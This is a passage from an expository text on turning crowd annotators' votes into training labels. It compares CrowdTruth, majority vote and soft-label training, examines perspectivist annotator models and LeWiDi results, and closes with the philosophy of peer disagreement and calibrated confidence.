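score(a) = V(a) / √(Σ_b V(b)²)

Suppose ten workers label each of two sentences "treats" or "prevents". On the first sentence, eight choose "treats" and two choose "prevents", so "treats" scores 8/√(64 + 4) = 0.97 and "prevents" scores 2/√68 = 0.24. On the second, they split five to five, and each label scores 5/√50 = 0.71. The table compares these scores with the results of the Dawid and Skene model, assuming that both labels are equally common and every worker is right 80% of the time.

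| Votes | Share for first label | Cosine score, first label | Cosine score, second label | Dawid and Skene probability of first label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 5 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 6 to 4 | 60% | 0.83 | 0.55 | 94% |
| 8 to 2 | 80% | 0.97 | 0.24 | 99.98% |
| 10 to 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | over 99.99% |

Both methods favour the majority, but the cosine score still clearly separates a six-to-four vote from a unanimous one. Aroyo and Welty treat the score as the probability that the sentence expresses the relation, which is a mistake if that probability should match the share of people who read the sentence that way. Each label on the evenly split sentence scores 0.71, which is too high because only half the workers chose it.

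Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, instead score each label by a weighted share of the votes. With equal weights, eight votes out of ten give 0.8. The weights come from three quality scores, all between 0 and 1:

- An item's quality is the average agreement between pairs of workers who labelled it. When each worker chooses one label, a pair scores 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. An eight-to-two split has 29 matching pairs out of 45, or 0.64, and an even split has 20, or 0.44.
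- A worker's quality is the product of two averages, one measuring agreement with individual colleagues and the other measuring agreement with their combined votes.
- A label's quality is the chance that, when one worker chooses it, another worker chooses it too.

Each score depends on the others. For example, if w_i is the quality of worker i and cos(i, j) is the agreement between workers i and j on an item, the quality of the item is

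Σ w_i w_j cos(i, j) / Σ w_i w_j

where the sums run over all pairs of different workers. The calculation starts with every quality score at 1, works out new scores, uses them as weights for the next round, and stops when they barely change. This way, a careful worker who happens to get a batch of confusing sentences loses less credit, because confusing sentences count for less. Similarly, one careless worker has less power to make a clear sentence look confusing.

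### How it compares with majority vote

*Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) compared an earlier version of CrowdTruth, which uses the cosine score, with majority vote on four tasks. Workers identified medical relations in 975 sentences, matched 3,019 tweets to news events, highlighted the words that describe events in 200 news sentences, and suggested keywords for 284 sounds. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a method's chosen labels that are right with the share of right labels it finds. A perfect score is 1. The last column gives the cosine score above which a label counted as correct.

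| Task | CrowdTruth | Majority vote | Experts | CrowdTruth threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical relations | 0.908 | 0.847 | 0.895 | 0.6 |
| Events in tweets | 0.955 | 0.932 | Not tested | 0.4 |
| Events in news | 0.956 | 0.544 | 0.963 | 0.05 |
| Keywords for sounds | 0.843 | 0.450 | 0.258 | 0.1 |

The gains were modest on the two tasks with a fixed list of labels and large on the two open-ended ones. On the open-ended tasks, majority vote missed most of the right answers because people choose different words. One worker described a sound as a balloon popping and another as a gunshot, and both descriptions were reasonable.

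It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the CrowdTruth formulas. Dumitrache and colleagues gave CrowdTruth the threshold with the best F1 score on each task, but kept majority vote at its usual cut-off of half the workers. Accepting keywords that only two or three workers gave might have closed much of the gap. The reference answers also partly reflect the team's judgement, because one of the researchers settled each case where the crowd and the experts disagreed. When the team used only the experts' answers as the reference, majority vote essentially tied with CrowdTruth on medical relations, although CrowdTruth still did better on the news and sound tasks.

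Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty tested whether the scores were useful for training in an earlier experiment, *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction* (2017). They trained a classifier to recognise sentences stating that one thing causes or treats another. For each sentence, the crowd labels came from 15 workers and cost $0.66, while the expert labels came from one medical student and cost $2.00. For "causes", the classifier had an F1 score of 0.642 with crowd labels, 0.638 with expert labels and 0.483 with labels from a single crowd worker. For "treats", the F1 scores were 0.854, 0.832 and 0.811 respectively, and the difference between crowd and expert labels wasn't statistically significant.

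These results suggest that a crowd can replace one medical student at a third of the price. They are less informative about ambiguity, because the team removed from the test the sentences its own members couldn't agree on, 32 for "causes" and 15 for "treats". Dumitrache and colleagues acknowledge that this was a disadvantage for a method designed to handle such sentences. Workers in these experiments also didn't judge any moral or political questions, so the results don't show how the method handles a conflict of values.

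### When a minority keeps disagreeing

CrowdTruth has separate scores for items, workers and labels, but not for groups of workers with shared values. Suppose that ten annotators judge a set of jokes, and that seven of them call every joke harmless while the other three call every joke demeaning. In a simplified version of the method, each annotator's weight is the share of colleagues who agree with them. That is 6/9 for someone in the majority and 2/9 for someone in the minority. The majority's share of the weighted vote is then

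(7 × 6/9) / (7 × 6/9 + 3 × 2/9) = 42/48 = 87.5%

The method has turned a 70% majority into 87.5%, although nobody has made a mistake or changed their mind.

The formulas in *CrowdTruth 2.0* give the majority even more weight in this case, because they multiply two measures of agreement. After the first round, a majority worker has a quality of 0.67 × 0.89 = 0.60 and a minority worker has 0.22 × 0.27 = 0.06. The majority's share of the total weight rises to 96%, then above 99% after the second round, and approaches 100% with further rounds. Giving less weight to unclear items doesn't help, since every joke has the same seven-to-three split.

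That safeguard works better when the groups often agree. If they disagree on half the items and are unanimous on the rest, and the labels are equally clear, the majority's share on the disputed items settles at about 81%. If they disagree on only one item in ten, it settles at about 71%, which is close to the true 70%. So the method is fairly safe for a large dataset with a few disputed items, but risky for one made up mostly of contested questions.

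Reducing a minority's influence can make sense when the minority is wrong about a fact, but CrowdTruth gives more weight to annotators who agree with each other, whether or not they are correct. If seven of the ten annotators believed a false claim about vaccines and kept repeating it, the same calculation would make that claim look almost certain.

Before comparing methods, Dumitrache and colleagues remove spammers, workers who answer without trying, using a rule that has a similar weakness. It marks a worker as a spammer if their agreement scores fall outside the standard deviation for the task. In the joke example, all three minority workers are more than one standard deviation below the average, so the rule would remove them. Dumitrache and colleagues say they want to catch workers who constantly disagree, not punish dissent, and they check a sample of the results by hand. Real workers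 are also less consistent than those in the example, so some dissenters would probably stay in. But a person who consistently holds an unpopular view does constantly disagree with most of the crowd.

Aroyo and Welty's safer rule is to class a worker as low quality only if the worker consistently disagrees with the crowd and doesn't generally agree with any other worker. The three annotators who call the jokes demeaning would pass, because they always agree with one another. *CrowdTruth 2.0* mentions that agreement between workers can reveal "communities of thought", but its formula reduces this information to one average per worker. Someone who always agrees with two colleagues and never with the other seven gets the same average as someone who agrees with all nine 22% of the time. A developer who keeps the agreement score for each pair of workers can tell a small community from workers who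 click at random.

### Evidence from real spammers

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested filters for removing spammers on two datasets in which earlier checks had identified the spammers. In one, 123 people, including 19 spammers, had rated 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 crowd workers, including 40 spammers, had answered 16 survey questions about their work. The researchers ranked the workers by CrowdTruth's quality score, removed those with the lowest scores, and compared the remaining answers with those of the genuine workers. They did the same using the average agreement between workers and using MACE, a model that, like Dawid and Skene's, assumes one correct label per item.

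CrowdTruth removed disagreement fastest, as measured by the entropy of the votes. On the harmful-language data, it also moved the average ratings away from the genuine workers' views much faster than the other filters. It soon became less accurate at identifying spammers than a policy of removing nobody. MACE and average agreement beat that policy on this dataset, but only while they removed less than 10% of the workers. On the survey, no filter beat removing nobody.

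The reason seems to be that CrowdTruth flags workers who disagree with the crowd, while most of the real spammers gave answers much like everyone else's. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat one answer, and a worker who always clicks the most popular answer often agrees with the crowd. MACE estimates each spammer's habits, so it is better at detecting someone who clicks "No" every time. When Fleisig and colleagues added simulated workers who clicked at random, all the filters did well. This may help explain why Aroyo and Welty reported that their worker scores were more than 90% effective at finding low-quality workers.

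The results come from only two datasets, and some of the people classed as spammers may have been genuine. Fleisig and colleagues also removed workers, which is harsher than giving them less weight. But the results match the arithmetic, and they concern the kind of subjective questions on which a minority's votes matter most. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of workers if the only evidence against them is how they voted.

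*NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical model that estimates a separate true label for each group of annotators, so members of a minority aren't rated less competent for disagreeing with the majority. In simulations, it recovered the labels of both groups even though the minority had supplied only a quarter as much data, and its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values. It was less accurate for the minority when there was more spam, and some items had too few minority votes to tell dissent from carelessness. With real annotators, someone also has to choose which groups to model, and a model that divides people by age would miss a disagreement between religious and secular annotators.

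A simpler solution is to judge annotators only on questions with known answers, as Nie and colleagues did. About one in ten of the items they gave workers was a hidden test on which more than 95% of earlier annotators had agreed. They blocked anyone who got fewer than 75% of these right or four in a row wrong. Votes on disputed items never counted against workers, so a careful dissenter had as much influence as anyone else. A developer could also mix settled questions in with contested ones, provided that the answers come from evidence, not just earlier votes. Passing these checks would show that annotators are paying attention, but not that they know enough about a topic such as the minimum wage for their disagreement to be informative.

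## Training on the distribution of votes instead of the majority

After dealing with careless annotators, a developer has to turn the remaining votes into a training target. If two annotators choose one answer and a third chooses another, a hard label sets the target for the first answer at 100%, and a soft label sets it at 67%. The choice matters because training adjusts the model's probabilities until they are close to the target.

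### How the target shapes the model

The only part of the cross-entropy that training can reduce is the KL divergence between the votes p and the model's probabilities q. A short argument shows why it is lowest when q equals p. For any positive number x, ln x ≤ x − 1, and the two sides are equal only at x = 1. Setting x = q_c/p_c for each answer that received votes gives

−KL(p‖q) = Σ p_c ln(q_c / p_c) ≤ Σ p_c (q_c / p_c − 1) = Σ q_c − Σ p_c ≤ 0

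The last step holds because the vote shares add up to 1 and the model's probabilities for the answers that received votes add up to at most 1. So the KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when every probability equals its vote share. This is true for votes on any question, even when they are a poor guide to the right answer.

A classifier reaches its probabilities by computing a score z_c for each answer and converting the scores with the softmax formula, q_c = e^(z_c) / Σ_k e^(z_k). Putting this into the cross-entropy, with natural logarithms, gives

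H(p, q) = −Σ p_c z_c + ln Σ_k e^(z_k)

The derivative of the first term with respect to z_c is −p_c, and the derivative of the second is q_c. The gradient is therefore the model's output minus the target:

∂H/∂z_c = q_c − p_c

Training moves each score against its gradient, raising the score if the model's probability is below the target, lowering it if the probability is above, and leaving it unchanged if the two are equal.

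One example of the effect is a tweet from Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi), a series of competitions for models that predict how annotators disagree. Its writer apologised for unfollowing someone who had shared a clip of unveiled women. One of three annotators called the tweet sexist and two didn't (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023, *SemEval-2023 Task 11*). The table shows how much training on each kind of label raises or lowers the score for "not sexist", calculated as the target minus the model's probability.

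| Model's probability for "not sexist" | Push from hard label | Push from soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.50 | +0.17 |
| 67% | +0.33 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.10 | −0.23 |
| 99% | +0.01 | −0.32 |

Training on the hard label always raises the probability, because no finite score produces exactly 100%. Training on the soft label raises the probability if it is below 67% and lowers it if the model is overconfident.

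A model can't fit every item separately, so it partly averages the hard labels of similar items. Suppose a model can't tell a thousand such tweets apart, and two-thirds of people would call each of them "not sexist". That answer would win a vote among three annotators on about 74% of the tweets, so a model that learned the hard labels perfectly would give "not sexist" a probability of 74% instead of 67%. With five annotators per tweet it would give 79%, and with 99 it would give over 99.9%. Hard labels therefore hide more disagreement when a developer pays for more votes per tweet.

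### What soft labels changed in experiments

The first large test used photographs. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers sort 10,000 tiny, blurry pictures into ten categories, such as cat, dog and truck. This produced 511,400 judgements, or about 51 per picture. Peterson and colleagues reasoned that people's mistakes are informative, because a network that mistakes a dog for a cat probably generalises better than one that mistakes it for a truck.

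Researchers trained eight kinds of image-recognition network on CIFAR-10H, a dataset whose soft labels record how people's votes were split. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on pictures similar to the training images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on less familiar ones, such as gazelles that counted as deer. The labels affected confidence more than accuracy. Networks trained on them were far less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

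Part of the benefit comes from learning which categories look alike, such as cats and dogs. To measure this part, Peterson and colleagues also trained on the average votes for each category, so that every picture of a cat had the same soft label. For one network, cross-entropy against the votes on new pictures was 0.54 with hard labels, 0.42 with category averages and 0.34 with each picture's own votes. Similarity between categories therefore accounts for more than half of the improvement, and the votes on individual pictures account for the rest.

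Singh and colleagues compared training on the distribution of votes with training on the majority vote, for both language and pictures. They used 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI with 100 votes each, 3,700 texts rated for politeness by about seven people each, and 1,103 CIFAR-10H pictures chosen to include many disputed ones. Even a blurry picture of a cat has a right answer, unlike a politeness rating. The researchers kept a pretrained model fixed, trained a small classifier on top of it, and repeated each comparison with ten random seeds (starting points for training). They measured accuracy as agreement with the majority vote.

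| Dataset | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL divergence, hard labels | KL divergence, soft labels | Reduction in KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 | 13% |
| Politeness | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 | 16% |
| CIFAR-10H pictures | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 | 32% |

Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but that is the figure for the pictures alone. The average across all three datasets is about 20%. The reduction is still statistically clear on each dataset, and soft labels didn't significantly reduce accuracy on any of them. The gain in accuracy on ChaosNLI may arise because a hard label gives a near-tie the same weight in training as a unanimous vote.

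The classifier's uncertainty also matched disagreement among people more closely, though the relationship was still weak. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the entropy of the classifier's output and the entropy of the votes rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which means that one accounts for only 8% of the variation in the other (0.28 squared). A developer who used this classifier's entropy to find disputed sentence pairs would miss many of them and pick out many undisputed ones.

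Noise in the votes can't explain much of this failure, because the KL divergence between Nie and colleagues' two crowds was about 0.04, compared with 0.32 for the classifier. Training the whole model instead of a small classifier might close some of the gap. On the pictures, soft labels raised the correlation from 0.35 to 0.49, which accounts for less than a quarter of the variation.

Evidence from political text is thinner. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) had at least three annotators judge whether tweets about COVID and immigration made arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. A classifier trained on soft labels found 71% of the tweets that did, and one trained on hard labels found 61%. But the test included only about 51 such tweets, so the gain is five tweets, and Pastor and Oostdijk also changed the training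 formula between the two versions. They took their soft labels from Dawid and Skene's model, so the soft labels represent doubt about a single correct label, not the share of annotators who chose each one.

### Training on one vote at a time

A model can also learn the vote shares without ever seeing a percentage. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) tested a method that draws one vote at random for each item at the start of every epoch (a full pass through the training data) and treats it as a hard label for that epoch. The expected loss is

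Σ p_c × (−log q_c) = H(p, q)

which is the soft-label cross-entropy. Suppose that the model already gives "not sexist" 67% for the tweet about unveiled women. In two epochs out of three, on average, the method draws "not sexist" and pushes the score up by 0.33. In the third it draws "sexist" and pushes the score down by 0.67, so the pushes cancel out.

Sampling labels from the votes adds noise to training, and items with more disagreement get more of it. Sampling increases the average squared size of the gradient on the logits by 1 − Σ p_c², where p_c is the share of votes for label c. This increase is 0.44 for the tweet and zero for a unanimous item.

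On CIFAR-10H with all the votes, sampling and soft labels did about equally well, with cross-entropy against the votes of 0.505 and 0.510, compared with 0.728 for majority labels. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh used only five votes per picture, sampling did better, at 0.560 compared with 0.586 for soft labels. They tested three ways of using single votes at four numbers of votes from 5 to 50, and single votes did better than soft labels in all 12 comparisons. One explanation is that the added noise stops a model from fitting the accidental vote shares of a small group too closely.

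The advantage is plausible but not certain. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh ran only five seeds per comparison, too few for any single difference to remain significant after correcting for 12 comparisons. The soft-label result also got worse between 25 and 50 votes, from 0.539 to 0.563. Extra votes shouldn't make the result worse, which suggests that chance can shift these results by about as much as the methods differ.

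Sampling failed when Gheibi and Ghazizadeh shuffled the vote distributions across pictures, so that a cat might have a ship's votes. Accuracy fell to 12%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The dataset contained as much disagreement as before, so varied labels aren't enough unless the votes belong to the right pictures. But shuffling also gave most pictures the wrong majority answer, so training on hard labels would have failed too. Peterson and colleagues' category averages are a fairer test of how much an individual picture's votes add, because the right answer generally still has the most votes.

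Label smoothing adds doubt indiscriminately, by moving a little probability from the majority answer to every other answer on every item. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiment, this made the model's uncertainty a worse guide to where people disagree than training on majority labels did. The correlation between the model's entropy and the annotators' was 0.21 with label smoothing, 0.29 with majority labels and 0.39 with soft labels.

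### The cost of few votes

CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI have far more votes per item than most datasets. If 95% of people would give the same answer to a question, three annotators will all give it 86% of the time (0.95³). Otherwise, at least one dissents, and the soft label usually gives that answer 67% instead of 95%. If people are split 60 to 40, three annotators will still be unanimous 28% of the time, and the soft label will show no disagreement.

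| Annotators | Chance of a dissent when 95% agree | Chance that a 60–40 split looks unanimous | Typical error in the vote share on a 60–40 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 28% | 28 points |
| 5 | 23% | 9% | 22 points |
| 10 | 40% | 0.6% | 15 points |
| 50 | 92% | Almost zero | 7 points |

With more annotators, it is more likely that at least one will dissent, but a single dissenter does less harm, because one in 50 lowers the majority's share by only two percentage points.

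How often a split vote indicates a contested question also depends on the mix of items. Suppose that 95% of people would give the same answer on each of nine items, and that a tenth item splits them 60 to 40. With three annotators per item, 64% of the two-to-one votes will come from the nine items on which nearly everyone agrees, so a developer who took every such vote as a sign of a contested question would be wrong most of the time.

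These errors partly average out. The vote share in a random sample of people matches the true share on average, so a model that sees many similar items can learn the true share even if each item has only three votes. The risk of learning the errors is greatest for unusual items, and for large models that can memorise each item's label.

In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on about 42,000 social media posts, each with one to five judgements about whether it was hateful or offensive. Training on the distribution of votes (soft labels) slightly improved the model's calibration and how closely its predictions matched the votes, but made little difference to how well it identified hateful posts. Its confidence often stayed high on posts that had divided the annotators.

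Khurana and colleagues also tried to work around the shortage. They found annotators who had each labelled more than 2,000 posts, trained a small model to predict each annotator's labels, and combined the predictions to estimate how a crowd would vote on a new post. The main classifier gave an answer only if its probabilities were close to that estimate. This did about as well as existing abstention methods on hate speech, and better on sentence pairs, where the researchers could train the crowd estimate on ChaosNLI's 100 votes per item.

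### Asking one person for percentages

Another response to the shortage is to get more information from each annotator. If every annotator is 51% sure that a picture shows a cat and 49% sure it shows a dog, they will all vote "cat", and the resulting soft label will be 100% cat. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) use this example to argue that developers should ask people for probabilities. They had 248 people label 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Each person gave the most likely category and its probability, could add a second category, and marked any categories that were definitely wrong.

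Networks trained on percentages from about six people per picture did roughly as well as networks trained on CIFAR-10H's 51 votes per picture. Cross-entropy on new pictures, where lower is better, was 1.37 with the percentages and 1.33 with the votes. Training on one randomly chosen person's answer at a time improved these results to 1.28 and 1.29, respectively, which fits Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's finding that single votes can work well.

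Six people giving percentages spent about 190 seconds in total on a picture, while 51 voters spent about 90, because a set of percentages took a median of 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a simple vote. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no clear advantage after accounting for time. It is more attractive when annotators are scarce, for example when only a few doctors can read a scan.

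The method has a more basic problem on contested questions, because a person's doubt about their own answer doesn't measure disagreement between people. Ten annotators might each be 100% sure whether abortion is acceptable and still split five to five, so one annotator's percentages wouldn't reveal the split. Collins and colleagues also asked participants to consider how 100 other crowd workers might respond, which is closer to what a developer would need. But people can be wrong about what others think, especially those they rarely meet.

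### Predicting each annotator

A soft label records how many people disagreed but not which people. One dataset in the 2023 LeWiDi competition has tweets about Brexit and immigration, labelled by three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three other people. Leonardelli and colleagues report that whenever the two groups disagreed completely, which would give a soft label of 50%, the Muslim annotators saw hate speech and the others didn't.

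Perspectivist models predict each annotator's label separately. In the simplest design, all annotators share the layers that process the text, but each has a separate small output layer, trained only on the labels that annotator gave. Counting the predicted labels gives a vote distribution. This works with six annotators, but with thousands, many output layers would have only a handful of labels to learn from.

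A survey of these methods, *Beyond Consensus* (2026), describes an alternative that scales better. The model learns a list of numbers for each annotator, called an embedding, and one network combines it with the text to predict that annotator's label. Annotators who vote alike tend to get similar embeddings, so the model can use other people's labels to help predict those of someone who has given only a few. It can also estimate how hundreds of annotators would have voted on a tweet that only five of them saw. If the predictions are good, this should reduce the problem of having few votes per tweet.

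Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, used this approach to let developers choose whose judgements count. A developer specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, divided equally between White, Hispanic, Black, and Asian American and Pacific Islander jurors. The system then follows these steps:

1. It draws annotators from the dataset who fit the description.
2. It predicts how each of them would rate the comment, and averages the ratings.
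3. It repeats the draw many times and takes the median of the averages as the verdict.

The system models each juror as an individual, so two women on a jury can disagree. The developer can see how each juror voted, and the system can find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. The juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people in the original dataset and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people, and they reversed 14% of the classifications. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone. Its error in predicting the average rating was also lower, at 0.27 compared with 0.41.

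The 14% shows that the choice of annotators can change what a moderation system does, but not that the moderators' juries were better than the original crowd. The figure also depends on how well the model predicts the labels of people who were rare in the training data. If only a few non-binary people labelled comments, the model has very little evidence for predicting the decisions of a jury with many non-binary members.

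Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, looked for such weaknesses across 46 datasets and 15 methods, including some simple averages. The methods made larger errors when predicting the ratings of annotators who disagreed more with others. The average squared error rose by 2.5% of the squared range of the rating scale for each standard deviation of extra disagreement. The result held when the researchers left out any one family of methods.

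This is awkward for models meant to represent minority views, but some of the extra error is unavoidable. An annotator who clicks at random also often disagrees with the others, and no method could predict their answers well. Lowmanstone and colleagues didn't separate careless annotators from consistent dissenters, so the size of any bias against dissenters is unclear.

The researchers also expected larger prediction errors for annotators who had supplied fewer labels, but found no significant effect. That is encouraging for models that have to learn from a few labels per person. However, the study compared different people and didn't test whether predictions for the same person got worse when some of their labels were removed.

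### What worked best in LeWiDi-2025

The 2025 LeWiDi competition tested soft-label prediction and individual prediction on the same data. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 15 teams, 11 of which also tried to predict individual labels. Two of the datasets, covering sarcasm in English and irony in nine languages, were large and had hundreds of annotators. The other two had 500 items each and the same four annotators throughout, who judged whether two questions meant the same thing and whether one sentence followed from another.

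The Opt-ICL team came first overall on both tasks. It started with a large language model, trained it further on more than 40 datasets with a lot of human disagreement, and then trained it on each competition dataset. To predict an annotator's label, it put as many of that person's past labels as possible into the prompt. The runner-up, DeMeVa, also relied on past labels but used only ten per annotator. The third-place team, twinhter, trained a much smaller model on pairs of texts and annotators, and beat both larger systems at predicting individual annotators' labels on the two small datasets.

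All three teams predicted individual labels first and then added them up to get a soft label. This suggests modelling annotators is useful even when a developer only wants the overall split, although the teams also differed in other ways, such as the size of their models. Opt-ICL's own tests support this reading, because past labels greatly improved its predictions while age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. Demographic details helped some smaller models, though, and the fourth-placed team, McMaster, gained most from nationality and ethnicity.

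The results were weaker on irony, where 506 annotators had labelled 18,778 exchanges. Opt-ICL got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always guessed the most common label. No other team significantly beat the baseline on individual labels, but most teams beat it on soft labels. Opt-ICL's estimate of the share of annotators who saw irony was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline.

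Even that score is hard to interpret because a typical exchange had only five annotators. If 30% of all people would call an exchange ironic, a model that predicted exactly 30% would still miss the five annotators' vote share by 17 points on average. Opt-ICL may therefore have been closer to the best possible result than its score suggests.

The leading systems did much better on the two small datasets. When predicting how similar an annotator would rate two questions, twinhter was off on average by 8% of the scale, compared with 36% for the baseline. But each annotator had labelled nearly every item and written an explanation for each label, and all three leading systems used the explanations.

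Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so Leonardelli and colleagues couldn't measure how well the systems would predict a new annotator's answers. A developer who wants to know how economists would divide on the minimum wage can't assume that a model trained on crowd workers' answers will predict this, and would need to collect at least some answers from economists.

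## What a calibrated percentage means when there is no agreed answer

A model that predicts votes well can give users the percentage of people who would call a joke sexist, say 60%. Treating that figure as the model's confidence that the joke is sexist requires a further argument, because the share of people who hold a view isn't the same as the probability that the view is right.

### From votes to confidence

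The argument would go like this:

1. Of 100 annotators, 60 answer yes and 40 answer no.
2. The annotators are competent to judge the question and representative of the people who are.
3. Their split reflects the state of the evidence.
4. So the model should be 60% confident that the answer is yes.

Suppose annotators are asked whether an astronaut on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye, and 60 say yes. Even if the annotators represent the public perfectly, their split reflects how far the story has spread, because most people have never checked it and are repeating something they once heard. The premises about competence and evidence therefore both fail. The right confidence in "yes" is close to zero, since the wall is far too narrow to see from that distance.

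The argument works better when experts agree on something the public doubts, provided that the experts are the ones voting. For example, if people who have reviewed the studies voted on whether vaccines cause autism, the share saying yes would presumably be near zero, which is about right, unlike the public's split in KFF's poll. But this improvement comes from changing who votes, and a developer can't choose better voters without first judging who understands the evidence.

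A pollster can survey a representative sample on whether abortion is morally acceptable, but it is unclear what would make the respondents competent to judge. Researchers normally measure competence by how often people are right, and here they have no agreed answers to check against. The split in responses also can't reflect the state of the evidence, since people who accept the same evidence still disagree. A poll can show that 60% of the people asked find abortion acceptable. Someone who believes in moral facts can also make sense of being 60% confident that it is acceptable, but the poll doesn't measure that confidence.

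The premises are most plausible in cases like economists judging the minimum wage. Even then, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a vote doesn't record how sure each voter is. If 60 of 100 economists vote "yes", 40 vote "no", and each is 90% sure of their answer, their average confidence in "yes" is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%. If each is only 55% sure, the average is 51%.

Combining the votes as evidence gives a different figure again. As Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority of competent, independent voters becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. List (2004), in *On the significance of the absolute margin*, discusses a surprising consequence of Condorcet's model. If each voter is right with probability p, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand, the chance that the majority is right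 is

p^m / (p^m + (1 − p)^m)

where m is the number of votes by which the majority leads. The percentage split doesn't appear in the formula. With voters who are right 60% of the time, a 6–4 vote and a 51–49 vote both give a 69% chance that the majority is right, because the lead is two votes in each case. A 60–40 vote gives 99.97%, as it did under Dawid and Skene's model. For a 60–40 vote to justify 60% confidence, each voter would have to be right just 50.5% of the time.

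Real economists aren't independent, because they read the same studies and learn from each other. The hundredth vote therefore adds much less than the formula implies, and 99.97% would be far too confident. But 60% is only a rough guess, and a developer who uses it should have some reason to think it's close to the right figure.

### When equally capable people disagree

Philosophers have debated how far a person should change their mind after learning that someone equally capable disagrees. Conciliationists think both people should move towards each other's view, while defenders of steadfast views think it can be reasonable to hold firm. If conciliationists are right, a model that has weighed the evidence might still have to move its estimate towards the majority view.

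In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, David Christensen (2007) imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 per person and the other gets $45. They have been right equally often in past disagreements, and neither is more tired or drunk than the other. Christensen thinks each should become about equally confident in the two answers. He also thinks that a meteorologist who puts the chance of rain at 55% should lower it on learning that an equally good colleague, with the same data, puts it at 45%.

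The friends might instead decide that both answers are reasonable and each keep their own. Christensen calls this attitude "live and let live" and argues against it with a case about two doctors. One is 65% confident in a diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment, and the other is 35% confident in it. If the first doctor thinks the second's reading of the evidence is just as good, it seems wrong for the first to rely on their own reading and put the patient through the pain.

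*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) defends the equal weight view, which says that you should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as your own. A peer here is someone you expect to be right as often as you are when the two of you disagree. Suppose you and a peer judge a long series of horse races without ever learning the results, and each time you disagree, you are 70% confident that you are right. By the end, you would be very confident that you are the better judge, although all you have learned is that the two of you often disagree. Elga thinks this is absurd, even if you really have judged the races better.

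Thomas Kelly objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. You read it correctly and arrive at 0.2, but your peer misreads it and arrives at 0.8. On the equal weight view, you should both move to 0.5, and you would have to do the same if the evidence had supported 0.8. Kelly's alternative, the Total Evidence View, is that people should take account of both the opinions and the evidence behind them.

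He also describes two peers who misread evidence that supports a credence of only 0.3. One arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9, so they split the difference and settle on 0.8. Under the equal weight view, this is reasonable, although neither has a good reason for it. The same could happen on a larger scale among annotators who share a misconception.

A conciliationist can reply that the person who has read the evidence correctly may be unable to tell that they have. Both peers in Kelly's case think they have read it well, and advising them to trust the correct reading doesn't help them find out which one that is. This reply is persuasive for hard problems with no independent check, but less so for vaccines, because people can go back to the studies and see which side has misread them.

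Kelly accepts that someone who knows only the two opinions could reasonably split the difference. A small classifier trained only on votes is in roughly that position, but a large language model isn't, because its training text includes much of the evidence as well as people's opinions about it.

Another objection is that the equal weight view would make people spineless by requiring them to suspend judgement on nearly every controversial issue. Elga replies that people have fewer peers than they think. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether humans have souls and whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and Ann thinks Beth was mostly wrong. So Ann considers Beth less likely than herself to be right about abortion, and needn't give Beth's view equal weight.

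Elga argues that if Ann set aside the whole cluster of issues to judge Beth's reliability afresh, she would lose so much of her moral outlook that she would have no definite opinion of Beth left. That may excuse Ann from giving Beth's view equal weight, but it doesn't help a chatbot that serves both women. The chatbot would have to adopt one woman's outlook to decide that the other wasn't a peer. Even if the equal weight view is correct, it therefore gives no neutral percentage for abortion.

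The equal weight view, which holds that you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own, may not be correct. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that philosophers who accept the view have peers who reject it, so by the view's own standard they should become less confident in it.

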